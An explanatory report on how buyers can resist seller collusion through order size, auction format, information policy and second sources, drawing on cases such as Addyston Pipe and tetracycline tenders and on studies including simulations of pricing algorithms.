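# Buyer power and procurement design against seller collusion

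## What do sellers need in order to collude, and what can a buyer change?

Collusion is coordination among sellers that keeps prices above the competitive level. It is explicit if the sellers communicate to agree on it, and tacit if they reach it by watching and responding to each other. Collusion in a tender or auction is called bid rigging. One unusually well-documented case involved a purchase of water pipe in St. Louis.

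On February 4, 1896, the St. Louis water department took bids for 2,800 tons of cast-iron pipe. The Howard-Harrison Iron Company of Alabama won at $24 a ton, against bids of $24.37 from Addyston Pipe & Steel and $24.57 from Dennis Long & Co. All three belonged to an association of six pipe makers, which had reserved St. Louis for Howard-Harrison and fixed the $24 price in advance. Eleven days before the tender, Howard-Harrison's vice president had written to the other members that he would need "two outside bidders". These details come from *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* (1898), the Sixth Circuit ruling that held the association unlawful. Another member, the Chattanooga Foundry, could have delivered the pipe at a profit for $17 to $18 a ton. St. Louis overpaid by at least $6 a ton, or nearly $17,000 on the order.

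Atlanta did a little better. The association had reserved the city for the Anniston Pipe & Foundry Company, which also bid $24, but a Philadelphia firm outside the association bid a dollar less. The buyer rejected all the bids and asked for new ones, and Anniston won the second round at $22.75, just under the outsider's first price. According to a letter reproduced in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.*, the Atlanta buyers threatened never to take another bid from any of the firms if they found proof of a combination. But the members could make money at $13 to $15 a ton at the foundry, and they assumed $1.60 for freight to Atlanta in their minutes, so the second price was still about $6 to $8 a ton more than they needed to make a profit.

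A buyer such as Atlanta can choose the size and timing of its orders, the auction rules and how much information sellers get. It can also keep a second supplier active, sponsor an entrant or buy jointly with others. These choices may make it harder for sellers to coordinate, but they can be defeated, chiefly by lock-in and by purchasing agents who side with the sellers. The same issues arise when the sellers are AI systems or companies that provide AI services. Most writing on cartels concerns law enforcement, and Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues argue in *Bidding rings and the design of anti-collusive measures for auctions and procurements* that this emphasis has obscured what victims can do for themselves. Public procurement alone averages about 12 percent of national GDP, according to Chassang and Kawai's *Collusion in Public Procurement* (2025).

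### Agreeing, noticing and punishing

To collude, sellers need a shared understanding of who will charge what, a way to notice when someone undercuts, and a punishment that costs the undercutter more than it gained. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) emphasizes detection, because a seller that can secretly break the agreement earns more than one that keeps it.

Sellers can agree to collude and still fail to raise prices if the agreement is poorly designed. The pipe makers first charged themselves a fixed "bonus" of $1 to $4 a ton on sales into each state and divided the money. Prices rose only in the reserved cities, because members still competed for orders elsewhere. In May 1895 they changed the system. A committee fixed the price of each job, the members competed for the right to win it by offering the others a bonus, and the losers protected the winner by submitting higher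 bids to the buyer. Howard-Harrison's bonus at St. Louis was $6.50 a ton, which left it $17.50 of the $24 price, within the range at which Chattanooga could have supplied the pipe.

Tacit colluders have no committee to set prices, so they have to find a common price by observation. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues concede in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003) that theory can identify which outcomes would be stable but is little help in predicting which one an industry will reach.

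Sellers notice undercutting mainly because a rival wins business it would not otherwise have had, but they also hear about price cuts. Stigler calculated that if rivals have a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one secret price cut, a seller that gives the cut to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of being discovered. With 1,000 customers, discovery is practically certain. Cheating therefore makes most sense on a few big orders. The pipe association made detection more reliable by having its auditor send every member a statement of all reported shipments twice a month.

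Sellers usually punish a cheater with a price war or a return to ordinary competition. In tenders, cartel members can also bid for the contracts they had set aside for the cheater, as the OECD (2025), the intergovernmental economic organisation, notes in its guidelines on bid rigging. Price wars cost the other sellers money too, so the punishment has to be one they will want to carry out when the time comes.

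### The basic condition

In a simple model, N sellers make an identical product at the same cost and set prices every period. At the collusive price they earn a total profit of π per period and split it equally. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a seller puts on profit one period ahead, so more patient sellers have a higher δ. If anyone undercuts, all of them price at cost from the next period onward and earn no profit.

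A seller that keeps to the collusive price expects

π/N × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [N(1 − δ)].

A seller that shaves its price slightly takes the whole market for one period. It earns π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the price is at least as good if

π / [N(1 − δ)] ≥ π.

Dividing both sides by π and multiplying by (1 − δ) gives 1/N ≥ 1 − δ, or

**δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.**

The threshold is 0.5 with two sellers and 0.8 with five. One of five equal sellers earns only a fifth of the collusive profit and can take the other four fifths by undercutting, so it must be more patient to keep colluding.

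*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a more general form of this condition for two AI sellers:

δ ≥ (undercutting profit − collusive profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit),

where each term is one seller's profit in one period. Putting in π, π/N and 0 gives 1 − 1/N again.

The condition is easy to meet if δ reflects only an interest rate R per period. Then δ = 1/(1 + R), and collusion among N sellers is sustainable whenever R is no higher than 1/(N − 1). For five sellers, that limit is 25 percent per period. With one tender a year and interest at 5 percent, as many as 21 equal sellers could hold the monopoly price forever. That is hard to believe of real markets. The result depends on assuming that the sellers have already agreed and that they see every price cut immediately.

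Ivaldi and colleagues relax the second assumption by considering two sellers who see only their own sales, in a market where demand sometimes vanishes for a period. A seller with no orders cannot tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has cheated, so sustaining collusion requires occasional price wars even when neither has cheated. If price wars never end, the threshold becomes 1/[2(1 − μ)], where μ is the probability that demand vanishes. It rises from 0.5 to 0.625 at μ = 0.2, and at μ = 0.5 the sellers cannot sustain collusion however patient they are.

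Real sellers also differ in size. In a two-seller market, a firm with a share s of the profit needs δ ≥ 1 − s, so a firm with a fifth of the market is as tempted to undercut as one of five equal firms. This suggests that cartels should be small and made up of similar firms, but Davies and Olczak, economists at the University of East Anglia, report that prosecuted cartels have six members on average and that the members often differ considerably in size, in sharp contrast to experimental findings on tacit collusion. Prosecuted cartels may be unrepresentative, but a plausible explanation is that sellers who talk, keep accounts and pay each other can collude in conditions where silent coordination would fail.

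The model leaves out legal penalties, product differences and capacity limits. Its biggest omission for this report is buyer strategy, since the buyer simply buys from the cheapest seller.

### How sellers rig bids

The OECD describes four common forms of bid rigging, and a ring can combine them.

In **cover bidding**, the firms chosen to lose submit bids that are too high or include terms the buyer is sure to refuse, so that the tender looks competitive. The practice has changed little since St. Louis. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined ten construction firms about £60 million for rigging bids on 19 demolition and asbestos-removal contracts, together worth over £150 million (CMA, *Construction firms fined nearly £60 million for breaking competition law*, 2023). One firm sent a rival its own pricing document and told it to "go some 8% to 10% above this"; it told a second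 rival to go 10% to 12% above (CMA, *Lessons learnt after demolition companies fined over £60 million for bid-rigging*, 2025).

In **bid suppression**, the losers stay out of the bidding or withdraw their bids. Kovacic and colleagues describe Oklahoma paving companies that agreed not to bid against Broce Construction for repaving work. Broce won, then gave one of them a subcontract.

In **bid rotation**, cartel members take turns winning. They don't need to pay each other, because each gets a turn, but a rigid rotation is easier to prosecute because it leaves a pattern that could not arise by chance.

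In **market allocation**, each seller gets certain customers, areas or contracts and the others leave them alone. The pipe makers' reserved cities were one such allocation, which they hid with cover bids. Stigler considered assigning each buyer to a single seller almost as efficient a safeguard against secret price cuts as fixing market shares, because sellers then can't win customers with a short-run price cut.

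Payments to the losers matter in most of these schemes because, under the condition above, they raise what a member gets from staying in. In the demolition case, a notebook recorded "100k owed" beside the name of one site, one payment arrangement exceeded £500,000, and some firms used false invoices to hide the payments. Rings also guard against last-minute cheating. In a US pipeline case that Kovacic and colleagues recount, a competitor filled in its losing bid and handed it to the intended winner to deliver.

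### Auction formats

Suppose three suppliers can do a job at costs of $17, $19 and $22 a ton.

In a **first-price auction**, each supplier submits one sealed bid, the lowest bid wins, and the buyer pays that amount. Each supplier bids above its cost and has to guess how high it can bid before a rival undercuts it.

In a **second-price auction**, bids are also sealed and the lowest bidder wins, but the buyer pays the second-lowest bid. The $17 supplier can bid $17. Its bid determines whether it wins but not what it receives, so padding the bid only risks losing a profitable job. If the others also bid their costs, it wins and receives $19.

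In an **open auction**, suppliers watch the price fall and drop out when winning would no longer be profitable. The $19 supplier drops out at about $19, so the $17 supplier wins at about $19.

If the two cheapest suppliers form a ring, the second-price and open auctions both end near $22, the cost of the one bidder outside the ring. If all three collude, only the reserve price, the highest price the buyer will accept, limits what the buyer pays. A ring member has more to gain from breaking the agreement in a first-price auction, so Kovacic and colleagues recommend that format where buyers fear collusion.

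### Buyer power and monopsony

Buyer power is a buyer's ability to get better terms than an ordinary customer could. Economists distinguish it from monopsony, in which one buyer can push the price below the competitive level by buying less.

Suppose a single dairy can resell milk for $10 a unit. Local farmers will supply 100 units at $10 each but only 80 at $8. The dairy makes nothing if it buys 100 units at $10, but it makes $160 if it buys 80 at $8. The 20 units it gives up were worth $10 each to the dairy and would have cost the farmers less than that to produce, so the dairy's gain comes with a real loss of output.

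By contrast, if a city could credibly threaten to buy elsewhere and so bring the pipe association's price down from $24 to $18, it would have no reason to buy less pipe and might well lay more. Oxera's *Buyer power and its role in regulated transport sectors* (2018) likewise distinguishes a monopsonist, which actually reduces its purchases, from a buyer with bargaining power, which gets a lower price by threatening to reduce them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called buyer power that offsets sellers' market power "countervailing power". The American Antitrust Institute's *Buyer Power* treats monopsony as generally harmful to suppliers, consumers and efficiency, but says countervailing power cuts suppliers' profits and can either help or harm consumers and efficiency.

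### Where each buyer measure acts

| What the buyer does | What it changes |
| --- | --- |
| Places larger, less frequent orders | The gain from undercutting, which grows while punishment moves further off |
| Chooses the auction format | The gain from undercutting the ring's price |
| Keeps bids and prices private | The ability of sellers to notice undercutting |
| Keeps a second source or sponsors an entrant | The number of sellers, N |
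| Buys jointly with others | The gain from undercutting, since the combined order is larger |
| Sets a reserve price or makes the product itself | The buyer's alternatives to paying the collusive price |

Adding a seller raises the threshold most when there are few sellers. A third seller raises it from 0.5 to 0.67, while a sixth raises it only from 0.8 to 0.83. The prospect of entry also raises it. In a two-seller model by Ivaldi and colleagues, a 50% chance each period that an entrant will force the price down to cost raises the threshold as much as a permanent third seller would.

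The buyer's alternatives work differently, because π cancels out of the condition. A buyer that can refuse to pay more than $20 reduces the profits from colluding and from undercutting in the same proportion, so in the basic model the sellers collude as easily as before, but at a lower price. Something like this happened in Atlanta, where the outside bid and the second round lowered Anniston's price by $1.25, but the association was still meeting in March.

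## Do large buyers get better prices from concentrated sellers?

A large order did not protect St. Louis from the pipe makers, but Galbraith thought that big customers would generally learn to protect themselves. He argued in *American Capitalism* (1952), in a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), that where a few large firms dominate an industry, they mostly stop competing on price, and customers or suppliers that have become powerful themselves then restrain them. Economists had assumed that only a seller's competitors could do so.

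He also claimed that this countervailing power develops on its own, so strong buyers should tend to appear wherever there are strong sellers. Customers have a reason to organize against a seller that overcharges them, and a strong customer can gain a share of the seller's monopoly profits.

Galbraith's clearest example came from the labor market, where the weaker side is the seller. The American steel industry still worked a 72-hour week in the early 1920s, and Galbraith credited the steel companies' power, more than any organizer's talent, with creating the steelworkers' union. American farm workers had no significant union because most farmers had no market power for workers to resist or share in. The exception was California, where large farmers did have power over their workers and there were repeated attempts to organize.

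Among buyers of goods, he pointed to the grocery chain A&P, Sears and other big retail chains. Such a retailer can start making a product itself, or give one supplier all its business in return for a lower price. More often it keeps the supplier unsure of the next order. Manufacturers plan production around these orders, so even the fear of losing one can be enough to make them grant a concession. Consumer cooperatives in Scandinavia served the same purpose and openly saw themselves as a means of fighting cartels. Small American housebuilders lacked this bargaining power and bought their materials in small lots at high cost.

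Galbraith set two limits on the idea. A buyer can take away only the profits that a supplier is earning from market power. Buyers also lose their leverage in an inflationary boom, when sellers have more customers than goods.

Stigler attacked the theory in *The Economist Plays with Blocs* (1954). He saw no reason why a bloc of buyers facing a bloc of sellers should eliminate monopoly profits when the two could divide them. A year earlier, Simon Whitney had raised a similar worry, that an organization big enough to force down its suppliers' prices may also be big enough to exploit its own customers (quoted in Gaudin 2017, *Vertical Bargaining and Retail Competition*).

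Galbraith answered that retailing is easy to enter, so a big chain that keeps its suppliers' concessions instead of lowering its prices will lose customers to rivals. This is reasonable, but it relies on competition among retailers to protect consumers, and countervailing power was supposed to have replaced competition. Galbraith later admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme". A&P was also an awkward example because, as Noll (2004) notes in *"Buyer Power" and Economic Policy*, the first of the government's lawsuits against the chain established that its buying practices had broken the antitrust laws.

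### Why a single seller may charge a large buyer more

In bargaining theory, whether a large buyer gets a discount depends on the seller's costs and on what the goods are worth to buyers.

Suppose one supplier sells ten units, five to a large buyer and one each to five small buyers. Every unit is worth $20 to its buyer. Each buyer bargains separately, expects the supplier to reach a deal with everyone else, and splits the gain from its own deal equally with the supplier.

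First suppose that costs rise with output, so that the first unit costs $1 to make, the second $2 and the tenth $10. A small buyer's deal adds the tenth unit, which costs $10 and is worth $20 to the buyer. The two sides split the $10 gain equally, so the price is $15. A large buyer's deal adds units six to ten, which cost $8 each on average. The gain is $12 per unit and the price is $14, so the large buyer pays $1 less per unit.

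If costs fall with output, from $10 for the first unit to $1 for the tenth, a small buyer's deal adds only $1 to the supplier's costs, and the price is $10.50. The large buyer's five units cost an average of $3 each, so its price is $11.50. It pays a dollar more per unit than the small buyers because its order also covers earlier, more expensive units.

Economists relate the effect of buyer size to the shape of the surplus, which is the total value of the trades minus their cost. Large buyers do better if each extra unit adds less surplus than the one before (a concave surplus) and worse if each adds more. Size makes no difference if each unit adds the same surplus. Since many manufacturers have falling unit costs, a large buyer facing a monopolist may well be in a weak position.

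*Countervailing Power* (Snyder 2008), a dictionary survey of the theories, mentions other reasons why size might help: cheaper delivery to a central warehouse, a more credible threat to make the product in-house, and the supplier's difficulty in reselling a large quantity if the deal falls through. Several other theories apply only when there are competing suppliers. In Snyder's own model of collusion, for example, sellers are so tempted to undercut each other on a large order that they have to agree on a lower price for it.

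### Size or the ability to switch?

Early tests compared whole industries. Economists added a measure of buyer concentration to existing regressions of sellers' profits or markups on seller concentration. According to Snyder, they often found that sellers earned significantly less when their buyers were concentrated. Galbraith would have predicted this, but it is weak evidence. Industries that sell to a few big customers may differ from others in technology or demand in ways that lower profits without any bargaining. The regressions also cannot show whether a large buyer paid less than a small one for the same product.

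Ellison and Snyder (2010), in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, compared the wholesale prices that chain drugstores (firms with four or more stores) and independents paid in the same month for the same drug from the same manufacturer, in the same dose and packaging. Their data covered 132 drugs, nearly all the prescription antibiotics sold in the United States from January 1992 to August 1996.

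Antibiotics suit the question because the number of alternatives varies widely from drug to drug. A drugstore has to stock a patented drug if doctors prescribe it, so the manufacturer is effectively a monopolist. Once the patent expires and several firms make generic copies, the drugstore can choose among them. Chains and independents have much the same alternatives for any given drug, so a difference in the prices they pay should mainly reflect their size.

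Hospitals provided a second comparison. A hospital can keep a drug off its formulary, the list of drugs its doctors may prescribe, so it can threaten not to buy even a patented drug if a similar one exists. The table converts Ellison and Snyder's logarithmic estimates into percentages.

| Type of antibiotic | Chains compared with independents | Hospitals compared with drugstores |
| --- | --- | --- |
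| Brand, on patent | 0.2% more (not significant) | 7% less |
| Brand, off patent | 0.3% less | 28% less |
| Generic, one maker | 1.7% less (marginally significant) | 14% less |
| Generic, several makers | 0.3% less (not significant) | 13% less |

Drugstore chains got no discount from monopolists and very small discounts from other sellers. Hospitals got far larger discounts, with the largest on off-patent brands, where they could switch to a generic and drugstores often could not. Buyer size is unlikely to explain any of the hospital discount, although Ellison and Snyder had no data on the relative size of hospitals and drugstores. When they wrote, the largest drugstore chain had over 6,200 stores and the largest hospital chain had about 170 hospitals, yet hospitals paid much less than chain drugstores. The true hospital discounts were probably larger than the table shows, because the data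 left out secret rebates, which drugstores rarely received at the time.

The chains got essentially no discount on generics with several makers, although they should have done best there if competition among suppliers makes size valuable. Ellison and Snyder suggest that competition had already pushed these prices close to cost. That fits Galbraith's remark that a buyer can only take profits that exist. If they are right, size helps most when suppliers compete enough to give the buyer alternatives, but not so much that prices are already near cost.

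Large British supermarkets get a larger size discount on some products. *Upstream Competition and Downstream Buyer Power* (Smith and Thanassoulis, 2009) discusses the UK Competition Commission's comparison of the prices that retailers negotiated with grocery suppliers. Order volume had little or no significant effect on the unit price of leading brands, each of which only one firm can supply. On secondary brands and own-label goods, very large retailers paid about 19 percent less than very small ones.

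To learn why, Smith and Thanassoulis interviewed buyers and sellers of milk. Three processors supplied most of it. A supermarket could drop one at three months' notice, and shoppers wouldn't see the change because the milk came in the supermarket's own packaging. Between November 2004 and January 2005, total sales hardly changed, but one processor's annual sales to the four largest supermarkets fell from 575 million to 350 million litres, while another's rose from 555 million to 835 million.

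In their model, this uncertainty helps large buyers if unit costs fall with output. A monopolist knows that it will serve everyone, so it treats each order as an addition to a large and certain volume. A big order is more valuable to a supplier that may lose its other contracts, because it guarantees some scale. Competition thus reverses the disadvantage that a large buyer has in the example with falling costs. If unit costs rise with output, the model predicts that the uncertainty hurts large buyers.

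Evidence from takeovers supports the same conclusion. Ellison and Snyder cite two cross-industry studies, by Fee and Thomas and by Shahrur, which generally found that mergers between buyers hurt their suppliers only when the suppliers were concentrated. Competitive suppliers presumably had no excess profit to lose.

### Insurers and hospitals

Health insurers buy hospital care for their members, often from hospitals with considerable market power. Alan Sorensen's *Insurer-Hospital Bargaining* (2003) examined the discounts insurers negotiated in Connecticut after the state stopped regulating hospital prices. Large insurers got at most a small discount for their size. Ellison and Snyder describe the size effect in Sorensen's study as small, while Smith and Thanassoulis say there was none. Being able to steer patients towards cheaper hospitals helped more than size. Unlike the antibiotics study,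 Sorensen's did not find that size mattered significantly more when the insurer had good alternatives.

Measuring an insurer's size is harder than counting drugstores. An earlier study by Melnick and colleagues measured it by the insurer's share of a hospital's patients. But Ellison and Snyder point out that patients who want a particular hospital may choose the insurer with the best deal there, so the low price may have caused the large share.

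Later evidence is more favorable to Galbraith. *Countervailing Power* (Alexander, 2020), a paper for the American Antitrust Institute that is generally opposed to the idea, cites several studies from 2010 to 2017 that found lower hospital prices where insurers were more concentrated. The most direct test is probably *Countervailing Market Power and Hospital Competition* (Barrette, Gowrisankaran and Town, 2022), which uses national insurance claims to examine whether strong insurers limit what hospitals gain from merging. The paper estimates that a typical hospital merger raises prices by about 4 percent where insurer concentration is fairly low and by only about 1 percent where it is fairly high.

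This countervailing effect is evidence that buyer size can matter. But unlike a chain drugstore, a dominant insurer can threaten to leave a hospital out of its network, and the hospital would have few other ways to reach that insurer's patients. Size seems to matter more when the buyer can also take its business elsewhere.

### Laboratory experiments

Experiments can vary one factor at a time, unlike studies of hospital contracts. Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2007), in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*, had a seller bargain with buyers of different sizes and changed only the shape of the seller's costs. Large buyers got discounts only when each extra unit cost more to produce than the last. This supports the theory's prediction that large buyers get discounts in such cases, but gives less clear support to its prediction that they pay more in others.

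Ruffle (2009), in *When Do Large Buyers Pay Less?*, varied the number of sellers and the sizes of the buyers to test the theory that large orders disrupt collusion. Discounts depended on a buyer's size relative to the others, and small changes in the mix of buyers or the number of sellers could create or remove them. Some small buyers paid a premium, which the theory had not predicted.

These results show that the mechanisms can work on real people, but they don't establish which of them operates in a given industry. *Buyer countervailing power* (2009), Ruffle's survey of the field, reports that laboratory tests had supported every explanation they examined, but that there had been very few tests.

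### Do lower input prices reach consumers?

A numerical example makes Stigler's question about the spoils easier to answer. Suppose a product costs $4 to make and consumers buy 20 − P units at a retail price of P dollars. One manufacturer sells through many competing shops, which have no other costs and resell at the price they pay. The manufacturer's most profitable price is $12, so consumers also pay $12.

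Suppose the shops now merge into a single chain. If the chain pays a wholesale price of w, its most profitable retail price is (20 + w)/2. If it negotiates the wholesale price all the way down to $4, it charges (20 + 4)/2 = $12. Consumers pay the same as before, and the $8 margin moves from the manufacturer to the chain. If the chain gets the wholesale price down only to $8, it charges $14, and consumers are worse off even though the wholesale price has fallen by a third.

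If the shops had kept competing and somehow won the same $8 wholesale price, consumers would have paid $8. So it matters whether buyers gain their power by no longer competing with each other.

More general models mostly give the same result. Gaudin analyzed a manufacturer bargaining with several retailers over a simple price per unit, allowing for many kinds of consumer demand. Having fewer retailers often lowered wholesale prices but generally not retail prices, because the remaining retailers raised their margins by more than they saved. In Dobson and Waterson's earlier 1997 model, however, mergers between retailers can benefit consumers if the remaining shops are very close substitutes and so compete fiercely. The benefit to consumers also depends on strong retail competition in von Ungern-Sternberg's 1996 model, though Gaudin criticizes its assumption that a retailer would not sell more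 after its input price fell.

Chen (2003), in *Dominant Retailers and the Countervailing-Power Hypothesis*, kept the number of retailers fixed and gave one dominant retailer more bargaining power. In this model, which is closer to what Galbraith had in mind, retail prices can fall. But consumers benefit only if the dominant retailer has smaller competitors. Even then the economy as a whole can lose, because retailing may become less efficient.

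American health insurers seem not to have passed their savings from mergers on to patients. Alexander quotes testimony by the economist Leemore Dafny that mergers between insurers tended to reduce what they paid hospitals and doctors, yet patients' premiums went up.

Alexander goes further and argues that a single buyer facing a single seller will almost certainly settle on charging consumers the monopoly price and sharing the profit, without needing an illegal agreement. That seems too strong as a general rule. Kirkwood (2012) argues in *Powerful Buyers and Merger Enforcement* that models of such markets usually predict more output and lower consumer prices, provided the buyer has no market power over its own customers. Where a retailer has that power, Alexander's warning is much more plausible.

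A city buying water pipe or a company buying software for its own staff has no consumers to exploit in this way. For these buyers, the harder problem is getting the discount.

### Buyers that profit from a cartel

Some buyers do better by helping their suppliers collude. A firm that resells what it buys cares about its costs relative to its rivals'. If it pays $3 for something that costs its rivals $4, it may earn more than if everyone paid $2.

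In the 1870s the railroads that carried American oil repeatedly tried to fix freight rates but kept undercutting each other. Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued in 1996 that Standard Oil, the dominant refiner and the railroads' largest customer, policed the cartel for them. It shipped so much oil that it could move freight from one railroad to another until each had its agreed share. A railroad that won extra traffic with a secret rate cut would lose it again, so it had little reason to cheat. In return Standard paid less for freight than competing refiners did, which helped it dominate refining.

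Toys "R" Us did something similar in the 1990s, when warehouse clubs such as Costco were undercutting its prices. It wanted the big toy makers to stop selling the clubs the same toys it carried. No toy maker wanted to give up those sales while its rivals kept theirs. Toys "R" Us therefore went from one to the next, passing on assurances that the others would also stop, and later relayed complaints when one broke the agreement. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the retailer as the hub and the manufacturers as the spokes. The Federal Trade Commission ruled it illegal, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2000. Kirkwood cites the case as an example of how a large buyer can harm consumers.

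In a case over its part in a conspiracy among publishers to raise e-book prices, Apple used countervailing power as a defense, arguing that the strength of Amazon, then the dominant e-book retailer, justified the scheme. Alexander reports that the majority of the appeals court rejected the argument outright.

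## Why do large, infrequent orders strain collusion?

During 1955 and 1956, five American companies offered the antibiotic tetracycline to the Veterans Administration at the same price, $19.1884 for a bottle of 100 capsules. The largest of these purchases was 30,000 bottles. In October 1956 a new customer, the Armed Services Medical Procurement Agency, asked for bids on 94,000 bottles. Two companies bid the usual $19.1884, but Bristol-Myers bid $18.97 and Lederle bid $11.00, which was about $770,000 less than the usual price over the whole order. Snyder (1996), in *A dynamic theory of countervailing power*, takes these figures from a textbook by Scherer and Ross, who thought the arrival of a large buyer had damaged the sellers' ability to collude.

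Nobody ever settled whether the companies had agreed on the $19.1884 price. The Federal Trade Commission overruled its own hearing examiner in 1963 and found that all five had conspired to fix prices. The companies challenged that finding in the Sixth Circuit in *American Cyanamid Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1966). In a separate criminal case, a jury convicted Pfizer, Bristol-Myers and American Cyanamid, which owned Lederle, in 1967. An appeals court reversed the convictions, and after a second trial a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York acquitted all three in *United States v. Chas. Pfizer & Co., Inc.* (1973). A large order works against both tacit and explicit collusion, so its effect doesn't depend on whether the companies had an agreement.

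The basic condition for collusion, δ ≥ 1 − 1/N, assumes that every order is the same size. Suppose instead that today's order is k times the usual one and that later orders will be back to normal. The usual order earns the N sellers a total of π at the collusive price, so today's order earns them kπ. A seller that keeps to the price expects

kπ/N + (π/N) × δ/(1 − δ).

If it undercuts, it gets kπ today and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the price is at least as good if

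**δ/(1 − δ) ≥ k(N − 1).**

A larger order increases a seller's gain from undercutting but not the punishment, which is the loss of profits on later orders of ordinary size. With two sellers, the lowest discount factor δ that sustains collusion therefore rises from 0.5 for an ordinary order to 0.8 for one four times as large.

An order's size therefore matters only relative to the orders sellers expect later. If a buyer makes every order four times as large from now on, k is 1 again and the sellers can collude as easily as before. A company that saw the armed forces' tender as the first of many like it would have had less reason to cut its price than one that saw it as a one-off.

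The tetracycline order was a little over three times the largest Veterans Administration order. With five sellers, an order that size raises the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion from 0.8 to about 0.93. If the sellers discounted future profits only because of the interest rate, they could have colluded at any rate up to 8 percent per period, so on these numbers Lederle should have held its price. It may have expected the arrangement to break down anyway, or suspected that another seller would cut its price first.

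The same caution applies to a buyer that purchases less often. If it combines m years of orders into one tender every m years, the condition for collusion among N sellers becomes δᵐ ≥ 1 − 1/N, where δ is the discount factor for one year. At 5 percent interest, five sellers can no longer collude once the tenders are five years apart. Two sellers can keep colluding until the gap reaches 15 years, which is too long for most buyers. Infrequent buying is much more promising if sellers have other reasons to discount the future, such as a patent about to expire or a fear of prosecution.

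### Saving the collusion with a lower price

Sellers that can't hold the usual price on a large order can still collude by agreeing, or coming to understand, that large orders get a lower price.

Suppose two sellers have a δ of 0.7, the product costs $8 to make and the collusive price is $20. An order four times the usual size would end their collusion at $20, because δ/(1 − δ) is about 2.33 and the condition requires at least 4. But if they cut their profit per unit on that order to 2.33/4 of its usual level, from $12 to $7, the price falls to $15 and neither gains by undercutting. For an order eight times the usual size, the price falls to $11.50.

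The sellers' total profit on the order is the same in both cases, 2.33 times what they earn on an ordinary order. So past a certain size, doubling the order halves the sellers' profit per unit.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, model collusion in markets where demand fluctuates. Sellers observe demand before setting prices. They charge the monopoly price while demand is moderate, but above a cutoff they lower the price as demand rises so that no seller is tempted to undercut. The "price wars" of the title are therefore part of the collusion rather than punishment for breaking it.

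Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, an earlier version of the paper, found to their surprise that cement prices tended to rise when the economy was weak and fall when it was strong. Folklore among economists at the time held that price wars came in recessions, and the cement industry was a favorite example. Rotemberg and Saloner also pointed to price wars among railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, which broke out when demand was high. This evidence is suggestive, but prices in a whole industry can move against the business cycle for other reasons.

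The tetracycline bids fit only part of this theory. They ranged from $11.00 to $19.1884, but if the companies had been protecting their collusion with a lower price for large orders, they should all have bid roughly the same reduced amount. It looks more like they had no common understanding of what a 94,000-bottle order should cost. The 1984 paper also has a simpler model in which sellers can manage only the monopoly price or full competition. In that model, sellers compete fully whenever demand is high, and buyers do better than when sellers can fine-tune the price. Tacit colluders may often be in that position, since they can't discuss what to do about an unusual order.

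The argument also depends on a seller being able to fill the large order at a reasonable cost. If unit costs rise steeply with output, a seller that undercuts the others won't want all the business it could win. Rotemberg and Saloner show that an increase in demand at an unchanged price can then even weaken the temptation to cheat. So a buyer gains little by making its order too big for any one supplier to fill.

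### Do the biggest buyers pay the least?

*Why do larger buyers pay lower prices?* (Snyder, 1998) applies the same reasoning to buyers of different sizes. In its model, a different buyer arrives each period, and a large one has the same effect on the sellers as a boom. One example has six sellers with a discount factor δ of 0.9 and no production costs. Three quarters of the buyers are small, and the rest are large and demand more at every price. Small buyers pay 0.50, the monopoly price for a small buyer. Large buyers pay 0.38, though a monopolist would charge them 1.00.

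In a second example, buyer sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The price now rises with size to a peak of about 0.67, for buyers of size 1.33, then falls to about 0.25 for the largest. A buyer of size 0.5 also pays 0.25, and smaller buyers pay less, because they have little demand and the sellers' most profitable price for them is low. Medium-sized buyers pay the most because their demand supports a high price, but their orders are too small to make undercutting worthwhile for a seller.

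### Pricing algorithms when demand peaks

In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) tested Rotemberg and Saloner's theory on software. Two sellers used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error, to set prices for an identical product. Demand switched at random between low and high, and each seller could see current demand and both prices from the previous period. The monopoly price was 3 when demand was low and 5 when it was high, and production cost nothing. The simulations ran until the sellers' strategies stopped changing, which typically took over two million periods.

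Very patient sellers (δ = 0.96) kept prices collusive when demand peaked. In about half of the runs, they settled on a single price for both levels of demand, 2.66 on average, and earned 81 percent of the monopoly profit. Ye then forced one seller to undercut by the smallest possible step. The cut paid off 31 percent of the time when demand was high and 17 percent when it was low. High demand made cheating more attractive, as the theory predicts, but the cheater still lost money on average.

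With a δ of 0.76, the most common outcome was that prices fell when demand peaked. In these runs, again about half of the total, prices averaged 2.11 when demand was low and 1.05 when it was high.

Two results count against explaining this pattern with Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, although it resembles what they predict. For this market, their theory predicts lower prices at the peaks only if δ is below 0.583, but in the simulations the pattern was most common when δ was between about 0.70 and 0.85. The sellers also failed the undercutting test, because a forced price cut was profitable about 55 percent of the time, so fear of punishment can't have held those prices up.

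The patient sellers' flat price may also be partly a result of the experiment's design, because their memory included the last prices but not the last level of demand. When Ye added demand to their memory, the flat price almost disappeared, and in 57 percent of runs they charged more at the peaks. In either case, sufficiently patient algorithms did not lower their prices when demand was higher, so the lesson for a buyer is much the same. Ye's buyers were also passive and did not try to create a peak.

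### Making an order large by waiting

In Snyder's 1996 model, a buyer can create its own boom in demand by holding back orders and then tendering for all of them at once.

In the model, a single buyer can use one unit of a product each period, and a unit bought on time is worth v. If the buyer waits, it can still fill the old need later, but the need is worth less. The parameter θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the value that survives each period of delay. With θ at 0.75, a unit that is one period late is worth 0.75v, and a unit that is two periods late is worth about 0.56v. A buyer that has waited long enough to need k units therefore has a backlog worth

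v(1 + θ + θ² + … + θᵏ⁻¹).

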